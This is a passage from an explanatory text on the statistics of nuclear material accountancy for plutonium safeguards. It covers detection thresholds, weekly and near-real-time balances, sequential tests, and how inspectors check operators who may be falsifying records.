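The 1% figure may be too pessimistic for a modern plant, but even with a lower figure, a loss of 8 kg is too small to detect reliably. In the previous section's example, where separate instruments with a systematic error of 0.3% measured the input and the product, σMUF was 34 kg for 8 tonnes. The detectable loss would be 112 kg, and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would be 8%. The error in one reference standard came to 16 kg on the input alone, nearly seven times the 2.4 kg allowed for the whole balance.

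### Why published figures differ

Critics of safeguards often give the detectable loss at Rokkasho as 246 kg. OTA's figure for an 800-tonne plant is 211 kg, and the table above gives 263 kg. All three are based on 800 tonnes of fuel a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% and a multiplier of about 3.3. They differ because they use different values for the proportion of plutonium in spent fuel, which varies.

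| Assumed plutonium in spent fuel | Plutonium per year (t) | σMUF at 1% (kg) | Detectable loss (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (OTA) | 6.4 | 64 | 211 |
| 0.93% (implied by 246 kg) | 7.5 | 75 | 246 |
| 1.0% | 8.0 | 80 | 263 |

OTA chose 0.8% as the average plutonium content for a mixture of fuel from two kinds of reactor, and estimated about 1% for fuel that has spent a long time in an ordinary light-water reactor. The operator's schedule implies 0.8% for fiscal 2030. If the plant later processed 800 tonnes of similar fuel a year, OTA's figure would be the closest of the three. The smallest detectable loss ranges from 26 to 33 significant quantities depending on the figure used, so the balance can't detect a loss of one significant quantity with any of them.

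### Missed losses and false alarms

The two error rates of 5% are a convention. In the 1970s the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts who advise the IAEA's Director General, recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false alarm probability below 5%. Lowering the detection probability from 95% to 90% reduces the multiplier from 3.29 to 2.93 and the detectable loss at full capacity from 263 to 234 kg. Even at a detection probability of 50%, the loss would have to be 132 kg.

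They can also lower the threshold, which catches more losses but also causes more false alarms. The next table shows the effect for a loss of 64 kg, or eight significant quantities, at Rokkasho in fiscal 2030, with a σMUF of 32 kg.

| False alarm probability | Threshold (kg) | Chance of detecting a loss of 64 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | 37% |
| 5% | 53 | 64% |
| 10% | 41 | 76% |
| 20% | 27 | 88% |

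Lowering the threshold is not a practical way to detect a loss of 8 kg. To detect it 95% of the time, the inspectors would have to set the threshold at −45 kg and investigate the plant even when it reported an apparent gain of 40 kg. They would then raise an alarm in 92% of the years in which nothing was missing. Only a smaller σMUF can reduce both missed losses and false alarms at once.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how common losses are. Suppose inspectors evaluate 1,000 balances, and in one of them someone has taken 3.29 × σMUF, which the test detects 95% of the time. The other 999 balances produce about 50 false alarms. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a loss at that plant from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 54, even though the test's false alarm probability is 5%.

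The proportion of one loss in 1,000 balances is invented, and nobody knows the true one. If one balance in 20 concealed such a loss, half of the alarms would be real. But when the missing amount is small compared with σMUF, an alarm is weak evidence of a loss at any plausible proportion. If one balance in 1,000 at a full-size Rokkasho concealed a loss of 8 kg, an alarm would raise the probability of a loss only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

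A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be real. With a false alarm probability of 0.1%, the 999 balances with no loss would give about one false alarm, and an alarm would have a 37% chance of being real. But the test would detect a loss of 3.29 × σMUF only 58% of the time. For a 95% chance of detection at this threshold, the loss would have to reach 4.7 × σMUF, or about 380 kg at full capacity.

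An alarm is thus a reason to look further, by checking the records, measuring again or cleaning out the equipment. That work is expensive, and Kuperman and colleagues estimate that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. They also note that frequent false alarms have led operators to ignore the alarms or even turn off the detection system. A more sensitive threshold, which causes more false alarms, can therefore result in fewer detected losses.

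Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists took the opposite view in the 2005 paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. He argued that people had accepted occasional false alarms at airports for the sake of security since the attacks of September 2001, and that safeguards on plutonium should likewise aim for a higher detection probability. A false alarm at an airport delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas one at a reprocessing plant may stop production and cast suspicion on a state. Still, an annual balance with a 20% false alarm probability would give one false alarm every five years on average, which might be tolerable at a plant that separates tonnes of plutonium. Accepting that rate would mainly improve the detection of large losses. At full capacity, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would rise to only 23%, compared with a 20% chance of an alarm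 when nothing is missing.

### A looser goal

The IAEA knew that accounting at some plants could not detect a loss of 8 kg. It therefore calculated what it called the expected accountancy capability, the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect at a given plant:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative uncertainty of the plant's input and output measurements, and A is the throughput between physical inventories. The formula is the 3.3σ rule with σMUF taken as a fixed percentage of throughput. Until the mid-1980s the agency used it to set an "accountancy verification goal" for each reprocessing plant. According to OTA, the goal was 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of annual throughput, whichever was larger.

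For a plant that reprocessed up to 30 tonnes of light-water reactor fuel a year, 3.3% of throughput came to no more than 8 kg, so the looser goal made no difference. Most reprocessing plants that had been under full safeguards were this size. This is consistent with the IAEA's 1985 claim that accounting could aim to detect one significant quantity at most of the bulk-handling facilities it then inspected. Japan's Tokai plant was an exception because it could process 90 tonnes a year. If its fuel contained 0.8% plutonium, its goal would have been about 24 kg, or three significant quantities. An 800-tonne plant with the same fuel would have had a goal of 211 kg.

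The looser goal kept the 95% detection probability but changed the amount to be detected. OTA observed that a plant could meet this goal and still lose well over a significant quantity in a year without an alarm. Kuperman and colleagues object that the IAEA lowered its standard to what existing safeguards could achieve instead of designing safeguards to meet the original standard.

The agency then phased the goal out, and its revised 1991 criteria did not mention it. Lyman reports that some saw this as a move towards stricter accounting, but suggests that it may also have been a way to hide how little conventional accounting could detect. Dropping the goal did not improve the measurements. The formula had at least shown openly how much plutonium could go missing from each plant, so a critic or a member state could have compared that amount with 8 kg.

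### Limiting the uncertainty itself

Another weakness of a rule that compares the MUF only with σMUF is that a plant with bad measurements passes it easily. If someone takes 4 kg from a plant with a σMUF of 0.8 kg, the test is almost certain to give an alarm. If the same plant let its instruments deteriorate until σMUF reached 4 kg, the threshold would rise from 1.3 to 6.6 kg and the chance of an alarm for the same loss would fall to 26%. An operator who wanted to avoid alarms, or to hide a theft, would therefore have a reason to measure badly.

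Regulators in the United States deal with this by limiting σMUF, which they call the standard error of the inventory difference, as well as testing the MUF. The limit for commercial fuel plants that handle low-enriched uranium is 0.125% of the active inventory. Plants that hold larger amounts of weapon-usable material also have to estimate the standard error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2013 draft guide for these plants, *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Material Control and Accounting Plan*, has a section on calculating it and a chapter on resolving alarms. The guide also covers tests of material inside the process and monitoring of individual items, which can raise an alarm before the next full inventory.

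The 0.125% limit stops measurements from deteriorating, but because it is a percentage, the σMUF it allows grows with the plant. Suppose it applied to plutonium. The invented fuel plant of the first section has inventories and transfers that add up to about 1,240 kg, so the limit would allow a σMUF of 1.5 kg. The plant's detectable loss would be about 5 kg, which is less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. The reprocessing plant of the previous section has an active inventory of 17,000 kg, so the limit would allow a σMUF of 21 kg, and the detectable loss would be 70 kg. Both plants would comply, but only the first plant's balance could reliably detect a loss of 8 kg.

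### Miller's criticism and the reply

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign and research group in Washington, Marvin Miller argued against relying on accounting at large plants, with Rokkasho as his main example. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, was about 0.1% of what the plant would process in a year, while the errors in closing the balance were typically about 1%. If the inventory came up short by about 8 kg, nobody could say with confidence whether plutonium was missing or the measurements were off. By the IAEA's formula, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg. Miller added that plutonium left in waste, such as the cut-up metal tubes that had held the fuel, could not be measured accurately and would make the discrepancy grow from year to year.

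Miller thought effective safeguards should meet the IAEA's detection goals. He believed that the credibility of the international system depended on meeting them, as did the quality of each country's own accounts, which have to deter theft by employees. He suggested better measurements in the chemical process area, better measurements of waste, and closing balances every week. The next section covers the effect of weekly balances.

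In Miller's example, any MUF above 123 kg, half of the 246 kg, would start an investigation. As the example of the 1,000 balances shows, the test cannot by itself give the probability of a diversion. People who repeat Miller's result sometimes overstate it. Lyman's paper, for example, explains the 246 kg as the amount that would have to be missing before anyone could be 95% certain of a diversion.

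The 1% figure is also open to challenge. Critics still use it, most recently Jones (2020) in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, which concludes that no country without nuclear weapons should have such plants. OTA cites a much lower estimate for the British reprocessing plant THORP, whose designers expected a σMUF of 6.7 kg for an annual balance taken after washing out the equipment. This was a design target, which the plant might not achieve. Even at 6.7 kg, the detectable loss would be 22 kg, or almost three significant quantities, and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would be 33%. Miller's conclusion about a single annual balance therefore holds even if the error is much smaller than he estimated, although the 246 kg figure would then be too high.

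The usual reply is that safeguards were never meant to rely on accounting alone. OTA accepted Miller's arithmetic but thought that judging safeguards only by the precision of the measurements underestimates them. A diverter has to carry or pipe the plutonium out of the building, and seals, cameras and checks of the plant's design make some routes harder to use. Early in the process, the material itself is also an obstacle, because the plutonium is still in a highly radioactive solution of dissolved fuel and a diverter would have to remove about 4,000 litres to obtain 8 kg. Near the end, 30 to 40 litres of concentrated solution would be enough.

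This shows that the balance and the other measures together are more likely to detect a diversion than the balance alone, but not how much more likely. OTA acknowledged that the contribution of the other measures was very hard to quantify. At a full-size Rokkasho with a σMUF of 80 kg, the balance has a 6% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity. To raise the overall chance to 95%, the other measures would need an almost 95% chance of detecting the loss on their own, if they work independently of the balance. Nearly all of the detection probability would then come from measures that the model safeguards agreement treats as a complement to accounting.

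When the other measures fail, the IAEA relies on accounting. If a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, it verifies the nuclear material, which at a bulk-handling facility means measuring it. In the process area of a large plant, the result may be too uncertain to show whether 8 kg went missing in the meantime.

OTA concluded that if the IAEA could not show that its other methods detect diversion with high confidence, it would have to admit that it could not safeguard a large reprocessing plant to the standard it applied at smaller ones. In 1995 the agency had neither shown this nor considered that it might be unable to. IAEA experts replied that no known problem had kept them from attaining their inspection goals at reprocessing plants. But inspectors attain such a goal by completing a list of prescribed actions, such as examining records, counting items and taking measurements. A plant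 can therefore meet its inspection goal every year even if its annual balance has little chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg.

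## What closing the balance more often adds

If a plant the size of Rokkasho closed its balances every week, as Marvin Miller suggested, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect could fall from 263 kg with a single annual balance to about 15 kg, provided the whole loss happens in one week. Weekly balances would not help detect a slow loss. If someone takes 8 kg over a year, each weekly balance is short by about 0.15 kg, a twentieth of that week's measurement error, and adding up the weekly results only recreates the annual balance.

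### Measuring a plant while it runs

For an ordinary physical inventory, the operator stops the plant and cleans out the equipment, which is too slow and expensive to do every week. In near-real-time accountancy, staff measure or estimate the material inside the process without stopping it. In *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981) designed such a system for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. They concluded that it would need few measurements beyond those already planned for process control and ordinary accounting.

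Staff can read levels and take samples in the tanks, but other equipment is harder to measure. They use a model to estimate the contents of a solvent-extraction contactor, where plutonium passes from one liquid into another. In the training manual that Pillay compiled, J. T. Markin describes a model that uses the flows and concentrations of the liquids entering and leaving the contactor. An international workshop began studying near-real-time accountancy for large reprocessing plants in December 1980. Its *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* recommended demonstrating the method in a plant under routine operating conditions.

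Whether a loss is abrupt (within one balance period) or protracted (over many) depends on how often the plant closes its balance. If someone takes 8 kg over four weeks, the loss falls within one annual balance period but spans four weekly ones.

### Weekly balances at a full-size plant

At full capacity, Rokkasho would process about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 154 kg a week. Suppose that the process contains 200 kg at any time, and that staff measure the week's transfers and each inventory with an uncertainty of 1%. The transfers then contribute an error of 1.54 kg and the two inventories 2 kg each. If these errors are independent,

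σMUF for one week = √(1.54² + 2² + 2²) = 3.2 kg

If inspectors accepted a false alarm probability of 5% in every weekly test, they would get two or three false alarms a year on average, and have a 93% chance of at least one. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%, they can allow only about 0.1% per week, which puts the threshold at 3.09 × σMUF, or 10 kg. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by 1.645 × σMUF. The smallest detectable abrupt loss is therefore 4.74 × σMUF, or 15.3 kg.

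The next table repeats the calculation for other balance periods, always with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year.

| Balance period | σMUF (kg) | Threshold (multiple of σMUF) | Abrupt loss with 95% chance of detection (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 80 | 1.64 | 263 |
| Month | 7.2 | 2.63 | 31 |
| Week | 3.2 | 3.09 | 15 |
| Day | 2.8 | 3.63 | 15 |

Daily balances are no better than weekly ones. Most of the error in a weekly balance already comes from the inventories, so a shorter period removes little of it, and the larger number of tests requires a higher threshold. For a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 8 kg with weekly balances, σMUF would have to fall to 1.7 kg. The operator would have to measure the 200 kg inventory to about 0.25% or keep only about 50 kg in the process.

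Hakkila and colleagues also found that frequent balances help less when the inventory is large. In Barnwell's separations area, which holds relatively little plutonium, the calculated chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg rose from 20% with a 360-day balance to 97% with a 7-day balance. In a store holding 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in solution, it rose only from 13% to 26%. With one tonne in the store, the chance with a 7-day balance was 99%. These probabilities allow a 5% chance of a false alarm in each balance. If inspectors had to keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% across 52 weekly balances, the chance of detection in the separations area would fall from 97% to about two-thirds.

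A diverter who knows the schedule can also split an abrupt loss between two balances. If he takes half of the 15.3 kg just before a balance closes and half just after, the chance of an alarm in either week falls from 95% to just over 40%.

When a weekly balance does detect a loss, it can do so soon enough to meet the IAEA's one-month goal for unirradiated plutonium, and it shows roughly when the material disappeared. The earlier warning makes little difference, however, if the inspectorate takes years to act on it. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center reports that some discrepancies at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe remained unresolved for years or even decades.

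### Losses that continue all year

The annual σMUF of 80 kg is based on the assumption that the 1% error on the transfers comes from a calibration that lasts all year. The error is then the same every week, so 52 errors of 1.54 kg add up to 80 kg. On that assumption, the two schemes have the following chances of giving an alarm.

| Loss | One annual balance | 52 weekly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg in one week | 6% | 27% |
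| 15.3 kg in one week | 7% | 95% |
| 8 kg spread evenly over the year | 6% | 5% |
| 263 kg spread evenly over the year | 95% | Just under 80% |

A loss of 263 kg spread evenly over a year is about 5 kg a week, half the weekly threshold, so weekly balances raise an alarm only if measurement error pushes at least one week's MUF over the threshold. The annual balance compares the whole year's loss with one threshold and detects this loss more often.

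Studies of plant designs found the same difference between abrupt and protracted losses. Hakkila and colleagues concluded that frequent balances could meet the IAEA's guidelines for abrupt diversion in the separations area, but that protracted diversion remained a problem because of the high throughput and unavoidable errors. Harms, Mullen and colleagues (1981), in *Design Features to Facilitate IAEA Safeguards at Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plants*, studied a plant that processed 1,500 kg of plutonium a year. The plant met the goals for abrupt losses, but it met the goals for protracted losses only after changes to its design and procedures. One change was to analyse the incoming powder and the outgoing pellets by the same method, so that part of the systematic error cancelled. The improvement for protracted losses thus came partly from better measurements of the flows, which would also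 have improved an annual balance.

### Why the sum is the best test

In 1981 Rudolf Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech showed that combining the weekly results more cleverly, for example by giving some weeks more weight, does not help inspectors find a slow loss if the diverter can choose the timing. Avenhaus and Zamir later presented the result as a game in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (1994). The diverter takes a fixed total, L, and divides it among the weeks as he likes. The inspectors see every weekly balance and may use any test with a given false alarm probability. The balances are written x₁, x₂ and so on, and their sum is S.

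Suppose first that the inspectors test only S. Each week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, so it appears in the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and cancels, leaving the balance for the whole year. A loss of L raises the expected value of that balance by L, whenever in the year the loss happens. The inspectors can therefore always achieve the detection probability of a test on the annual balance, and the diverter cannot reduce it by changing when the material is taken.

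It remains to show that the diverter can stop them from doing better. For each week i, let

bᵢ = (covariance of xᵢ and S) / (variance of S)

This is the share of an error in the yearly total that, on average, appears in week i. The shares add up to 1. Let the diverter take bᵢ × L in week i, which he can do as long as no share is negative. Now split each balance into two parts:

xᵢ = bᵢ × S + uᵢ

bᵢ is defined so that the remainder uᵢ is uncorrelated with S. If the errors are normally distributed, the remainders are therefore independent of S. They average zero if nothing is missing. This remains true if the diverter follows his plan, because the expected values of xᵢ and bᵢ × S both rise by bᵢ × L.

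The remainders therefore behave the same way with and without the loss, so all the evidence is in S. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test gives an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. This is the test of the annual balance, so no other test can guarantee a higher detection probability.

In the Rokkasho example, the diverter's best plan is to take almost the same amount every week, with about 3% more in the first and last weeks. A steady loss is hard to detect because it looks like a small calibration error, which also shifts every balance by the same amount.

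According to Shoman, if the goal is to detect a loss within three months, the most sensitive test for the worst-case loss is one three-month balance, and monthly balances do not improve it. The same reasoning applies to dividing a plant into smaller balance areas. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but the proof above holds for any covariances, including those caused by systematic errors. Shoman also reports that Tom Burr and Michael Hamada of Los Alamos later reached the same conclusion with systematic errors included.

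The theorem assumes that the inspectors don't know when the loss occurred. If they did, they could give more weight to the right weeks and do better than the sum. The theorem also treats a loss discovered in December as no worse than one discovered in February. Avenhaus and Zamir dropped this second assumption in a game with two periods, where early detection is valuable and the diverter can abandon his plan if the first MUF looks too high. In that game the inspectors do test the first balance, and they set a lower threshold for the second when the first MUF is high. The equations were too complicated to solve by hand, so these results were calculated numerically.

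The theorem also treats the period as fixed, but a diverter can start between inventories. If he takes 263 kg between the middle of one year and the middle of the next, each annual balance is short by about 131 kg and has an even chance of giving an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is then about 75% instead of 95%. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) compared tests over one-year and two-year periods and argued that near-real-time accountancy should use tests that either give an alarm or continue as each result arrives.

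### Tests that use the results as they arrive

The simplest running test uses the cumulative MUF (CUMUF), the sum of every MUF so far. Each week the staff add the new MUF to the total and compare the result with that week's threshold. At the end of the year, this total is the S of the theorem, so the test suits a loss that continues over the whole period. It works less well for a loss that starts late, because the total already contains months of error. In the Rokkasho example, the cumulative MUF has an uncertainty of about 4 kg after two weeks and 77 kg after 50. A 15 kg loss is well above the uncertainty at two weeks but well below it at 50.

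A second approach removes the correlations between the balances. Successive MUF values are related because they share an inventory. If staff measure one week's closing inventory too low, that week shows an apparent loss and the next shows an apparent gain. A calibration error has the opposite effect, because it shifts every week in the same direction. Statisticians in the 1980s developed a transformed series called the standardized independent transformed MUF (SITMUF), which allows for both effects. Each week the analyst

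1. predicts the new MUF from all the earlier ones, using the covariances that the error model gives;
2. subtracts the prediction from the MUF that the staff actually found;
3. divides the difference by its standard deviation.

In the example, a MUF of +6 kg in the first week leads to a prediction of −0.9 kg for the second. If the second MUF is +2 kg, it is 2.9 kg above the prediction. The standard deviation of this difference is 3.2 kg, so the SITMUF is 2.9/3.2, or about 0.9. In matrix form, the analyst writes the covariance matrix of the balances as C × Cᵀ, where C has only zeros above its diagonal, and multiplies the list of MUF values by the inverse of C to get the SITMUF values.

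If nothing is missing and the covariances are right, the SITMUF values are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Shoman points out that the alarm thresholds then depend only on the number of balances, so analysts do not have to calculate them separately for each plant. The predictions also improve as data accumulate. If the calibration error in the example stays constant and the inventory errors are random, the uncertainty of the difference falls from 3.2 kg in the first week to 2.3 kg in the thirteenth and 2.1 kg in the last. The detectable abrupt loss also falls, from 15 kg to 11 kg and then to 10 kg. But the calculation treats a steady loss like a constant calibration error. After a few months, the predictions include most of the loss, and the SITMUF values return towards zero while material continues to disappear.

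Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, looks for a run of high values. It keeps a running score:

new score = old score + this week's value − k, or zero if the result is negative

The test raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, h. Each week the analyst subtracts the allowance, k, so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up. The next table applies the test to invented SITMUF values with k = 0.5 and h = 5. These settings give about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year of weekly balances.

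| Week | SITMUF | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single value reaches the weekly threshold of 3.09, but five high values in a row cause an alarm. Because the score resets at zero, apparent gains early in the year cannot hide a later loss the way they can in the cumulative MUF. The test is therefore suited to detecting a loss that begins at an unknown time and lasts several weeks, whether from theft or from a leak like the one at the British THORP plant, described in a later section.

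Shoman's rule of thumb is to set k at half the loss per balance that inspectors want to detect, measured in standard deviations. A low k suits small, lasting losses and a high k suits abrupt ones, so inspectors may run two Page's tests, but they must divide the permitted false alarm probability between them. A loss of 8 kg over a year is still too small to detect this way, because it raises each week's value by at most about 0.07 standard deviations, while a k of 0.5 subtracts about seven times as much.

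| Test | Detects best | Detects poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly MUF against a threshold | A large loss in one week | A loss over many weeks |
| Cumulative MUF | A loss over the whole period, especially one that starts early | A loss that starts late |
| SITMUF against a threshold | A large loss in one week, after some months of data | A small, steady loss |
| Page's test, high k | A loss concentrated in one or a few weeks | A small loss over many weeks |
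| Page's test, low k | A moderate loss over many weeks | A loss much smaller than k each week |

Researchers have compared many such tests without finding one that is best for every loss. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, judged two versions of Page's test and a related procedure by how soon they detected a loss and how often they detected an abrupt one. A German study, *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, compared tests on protracted losses at an industrial-scale plant and discussed how one might choose the best test, but did not recommend any. Annibal's 1990 thesis on the Dounreay reprocessing plant in Scotland, *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy*, reported that there was still no standard technique. Frey, Bakel and colleagues report in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating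 the value of process monitoring* that, at Rokkasho, even the most optimistic near-real-time methods in use have a low chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

### Whether the error estimates are good enough

All these tests assume that the analyst knows the size of the measurement errors and how they are related. Statisticians have disagreed about how much to rely on such assumptions. Speed and Culpin (1986), in *The Role of Statistics in Nuclear-Materials Accounting*, criticised the existing criteria and procedures for detecting diversion and proposed alternatives. Publication in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* brought the problem to statisticians outside the nuclear laboratories.

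In the Rokkasho example, the uncertainty of the yearly total depends on whether the 1% transfer error is the same all year or changes independently every week. The weekly σMUF is 3.2 kg in both cases, so a single week's balance cannot show which assumption is right. But the uncertainty of the yearly total is 80 kg in the first case and 11 kg in the second, and the detectable protracted loss is 263 kg or 38 kg. If the inspectors assume independent errors and the error is really shared, they will set the threshold for the yearly total at 19 kg and have a 41% chance of a false alarm. If they make the opposite mistake, they will set it at 132 kg and almost certainly miss a loss of 38 kg.

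The more elaborate tests are also more vulnerable to such mistakes. A threshold on one week's MUF requires one standard deviation, whereas SITMUF for a year of weekly balances requires 52 variances and 1,326 covariances. A model of the plant generates all of these values from far fewer assumptions, so one wrong assumption about calibration can affect hundreds of them.

Supporters of these methods accept that the estimates matter. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, call the covariance matrix the key quantity that determines the chance of detecting a loss. In their 2013 paper, they examined the effects of uncertainty in the matrix itself. Annibal concluded from the Dounreay work that statistical tests give meaningful results only if analysts thoroughly understand the plant's operation, measurement system and calibration methods.

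One remedy is to correct the assumed errors with data from the plant. The analyst can compare the scatter of past MUF values with the model's prediction, and increase the variances if the real values scatter more. This uncovers sources of error that the model left out, but it requires data from a period when the analyst can be sure nobody removed material. If a diversion was already under way, the analyst may mistake its effects for ordinary plant behaviour and set the thresholds too high to detect it.

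## Checking an operator who may be falsifying the accounts

All the tests described so far use the operator's own figures. If a state takes plutonium and also changes the records, the MUF looks normal and no test of it will give an alarm. IAEA inspectors therefore remeasure some of the material themselves and correct the balance for any differences they find. The corrected balance is harder to falsify but less precise, because the inspectors' instruments are usually less accurate than the operator's and the inspectors can measure only part of the stock.

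### Hiding a removal in the books

Suppose a plant ends the year with 500 cans, each holding 400 grams of plutonium, or 200 kg in total. Its σMUF is 1 kg, so inspectors investigate a MUF above 1.6 kg. Shortly before the stock-taking, the state empties 20 of the cans, taking 8 kg, or one significant quantity. The staff can then record those cans as empty or falsely list them as full.

| Entry (kg of plutonium) | Nothing removed | 8 kg removed, true records | 8 kg removed, false records |
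|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Additions | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| Removals | 499.4 | 499.4 | 499.4 |
| Book inventory | 200.6 | 200.6 | 200.6 |
| Ending inventory | 200.0 | 192.0 | 200.0 |
| MUF | +0.6 | +8.6 | +0.6 |

The overstated ending inventory hides the whole loss. It also becomes next year's beginning inventory, so the next balance will look normal as long as the empty cans stay on the inventory list. If the plant ships them, the false figure moves to the recipient's accounts. Hakkila and colleagues point out that an overstated output from one balance area becomes an overstated input to the next, so inspectors have to compare their results across areas.

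The state could also understate what came in or overstate what went out. The IAEA warns of "MUF tuners", entries such as discards, transfers to waste or corrections to earlier declarations, which the operator can adjust until the MUF has the desired value if nobody verifies them. Another method is to borrow real material from a second plant for the day of the inspection.

The IAEA calls falsifying records "diversion into D", after the statistic inspectors use to look for it. In "diversion into MUF", by contrast, the records are true.

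### The D statistic

The inspectors choose a random sample from the operator's itemised list, for example 70 of the 500 cans. They measure each sampled can and subtract their result from the operator's figure. Suppose the state had taken 16 grams from every can instead of emptying 20 cans. The operator declares 400 grams per can, but the inspectors find an average of 384 grams. Multiplying the average difference of 16 grams by 500 cans gives an estimated overstatement of 8 kg.

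Pillay, Picard and Hafer (1989), in *Materials Accounting and International Safeguards for MOX Facilities*, set out the full calculation. The inspectors make such an estimate for each part of the balance and combine the estimates with the same signs as in the MUF:

D = beginning inventory difference + additions difference − removals difference − ending inventory difference

If only the ending inventory is false, D is −8 kg. The corrected balance is MUF − D = 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 kg, the same as if the staff had kept true records. If the inspectors have sampled every part of the balance, MUF − D estimates the MUF they would have found by measuring everything themselves.

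Checking the operator's accounts works only if the inspectors' figures are independent of the operator's. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1969, its inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied readings from the operator's instruments. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) says that the experience showed the need for more independent measurements, but that these took many years to develop.

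### What the inspectors' own errors add

Inspectors cannot send hundreds of samples to a laboratory, so they measure most cans from the outside by counting the neutrons or gamma rays that the plutonium emits. Suppose their counter has a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 1%. The systematic error applies to the whole 200 kg stock, so it contributes 2 kg. The random error is 20 grams per can. Averaged over 70 cans, it falls to 2.4 grams, which becomes 1.2 kg when the inspectors scale it up to 500 cans. Together, the two errors give the remeasured inventory an uncertainty of 2.3 kg.

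If the rest of the balance adds 1 kg of uncertainty, the uncertainty of MUF − D is 2.5 kg. By the 3.3σ rule, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect rises from 3.3 kg with an honest operator to 8.3 kg with one who may be lying. A larger sample would help little, because even measuring all 500 cans would reduce the uncertainty of the inventory only from 2.3 to 2.0 kg.

So far the inspectors have remeasured only the ending inventory, so the state could falsify the receipts or shipments instead. If the inspectors checked those too, with separate instruments that each had a systematic error of 1%, each flow would add about 5 kg of uncertainty. The detectable loss would then be about 24 kg.

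Pillay and colleagues found a similar effect when they modelled an automated fuel line like one at Hanford in Washington State, which was to process about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. The operator's MUF over two months had a limit of error of about 2.1 kg. If this means two standard deviations, as was customary, σMUF was about 1 kg. The standard deviation of MUF − D was more than five times as large, so the detectable loss was about 3.5 kg using MUF but more than 17 kg using MUF − D.

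Less accurate instruments and limited samples explain part of this increase. Material that stays in storage throughout the period also contributes. Its recorded value cancels out of the operator's balance, but someone could have emptied the containers, so the inspectors have to measure them again, and each new measurement adds error.

Hakkila and colleagues were more optimistic about Barnwell's separations area. Their 97% detection probability for a weekly balance applies to inspectors who use only their own data. The probability fell only to 94% if the inspectors also used unverified figures from the operator and tested for falsification. But this assumes that the inspectors can measure about as accurately as the operator, or can verify the operator's measurements and use them as their own.

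Falsification can make D less reliable. If 20 of the 500 cans are empty, a sample of 70 contains 2.8 of them on average. Each empty can the inspectors find adds 2.9 kg to the estimated overstatement, so the estimate is zero if they find none, 8.6 kg if they find three and 17 kg if they find six. According to *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, falsification widens the spread of both D and MUF − D, and their distributions can be far from normal. In this example, though, a single empty can would be enough for inspectors to start an investigation without waiting for the statistic.

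### How many items to check

Suppose a store contains N items, of which d are false, and the inspectors check n at random. The chance that any particular false item escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is approximately (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. If the inspectors accept a probability β of missing them all, then

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

With 500 items, 20 of them false, and β = 5%, the result is 69.6, so the inspectors check 70. The formula slightly overstates the number needed, since a sample of 70 has only a 4.6% chance of missing all 20.

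The inspectors do not know d, the number of falsified cans, so they calculate it from the amount of material they want to detect. If each can holds 400 grams, a state must empty at least 20 cans to obtain 8 kg. The IAEA commonly uses three levels of verification, with detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. For this store, inspectors must check 55, 18 and 6 cans respectively. The real probability may be lower, because an instrument can fail to detect a falsified can that the inspectors check.

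This matters most when the state takes a little material from each of many cans. The next table shows three ways to take 8 kg and the sample size needed for each to have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified can.

| Taken from each can | False cans | Cans to check | What the instrument must detect | IAEA term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 g | 20 | 70 | An empty can or a dummy | Gross defect |
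| 200 g | 40 | 37 | Half the plutonium missing | Partial defect |
| 20 g | 400 | 4 | 5% of the plutonium missing | Bias defect |

To find a few empty cans, inspectors need an instrument fast enough to use on many items, but it can be crude. If most cans are missing 20 grams, almost any sample will include a falsified one, but the instrument must be accurate enough to detect the shortfall. A counter with a random error of 5% and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations would flag such a can only about 2% of the time. Inspectors therefore divide the sample among several methods, using quick checks on most items and laboratory analysis on a few.

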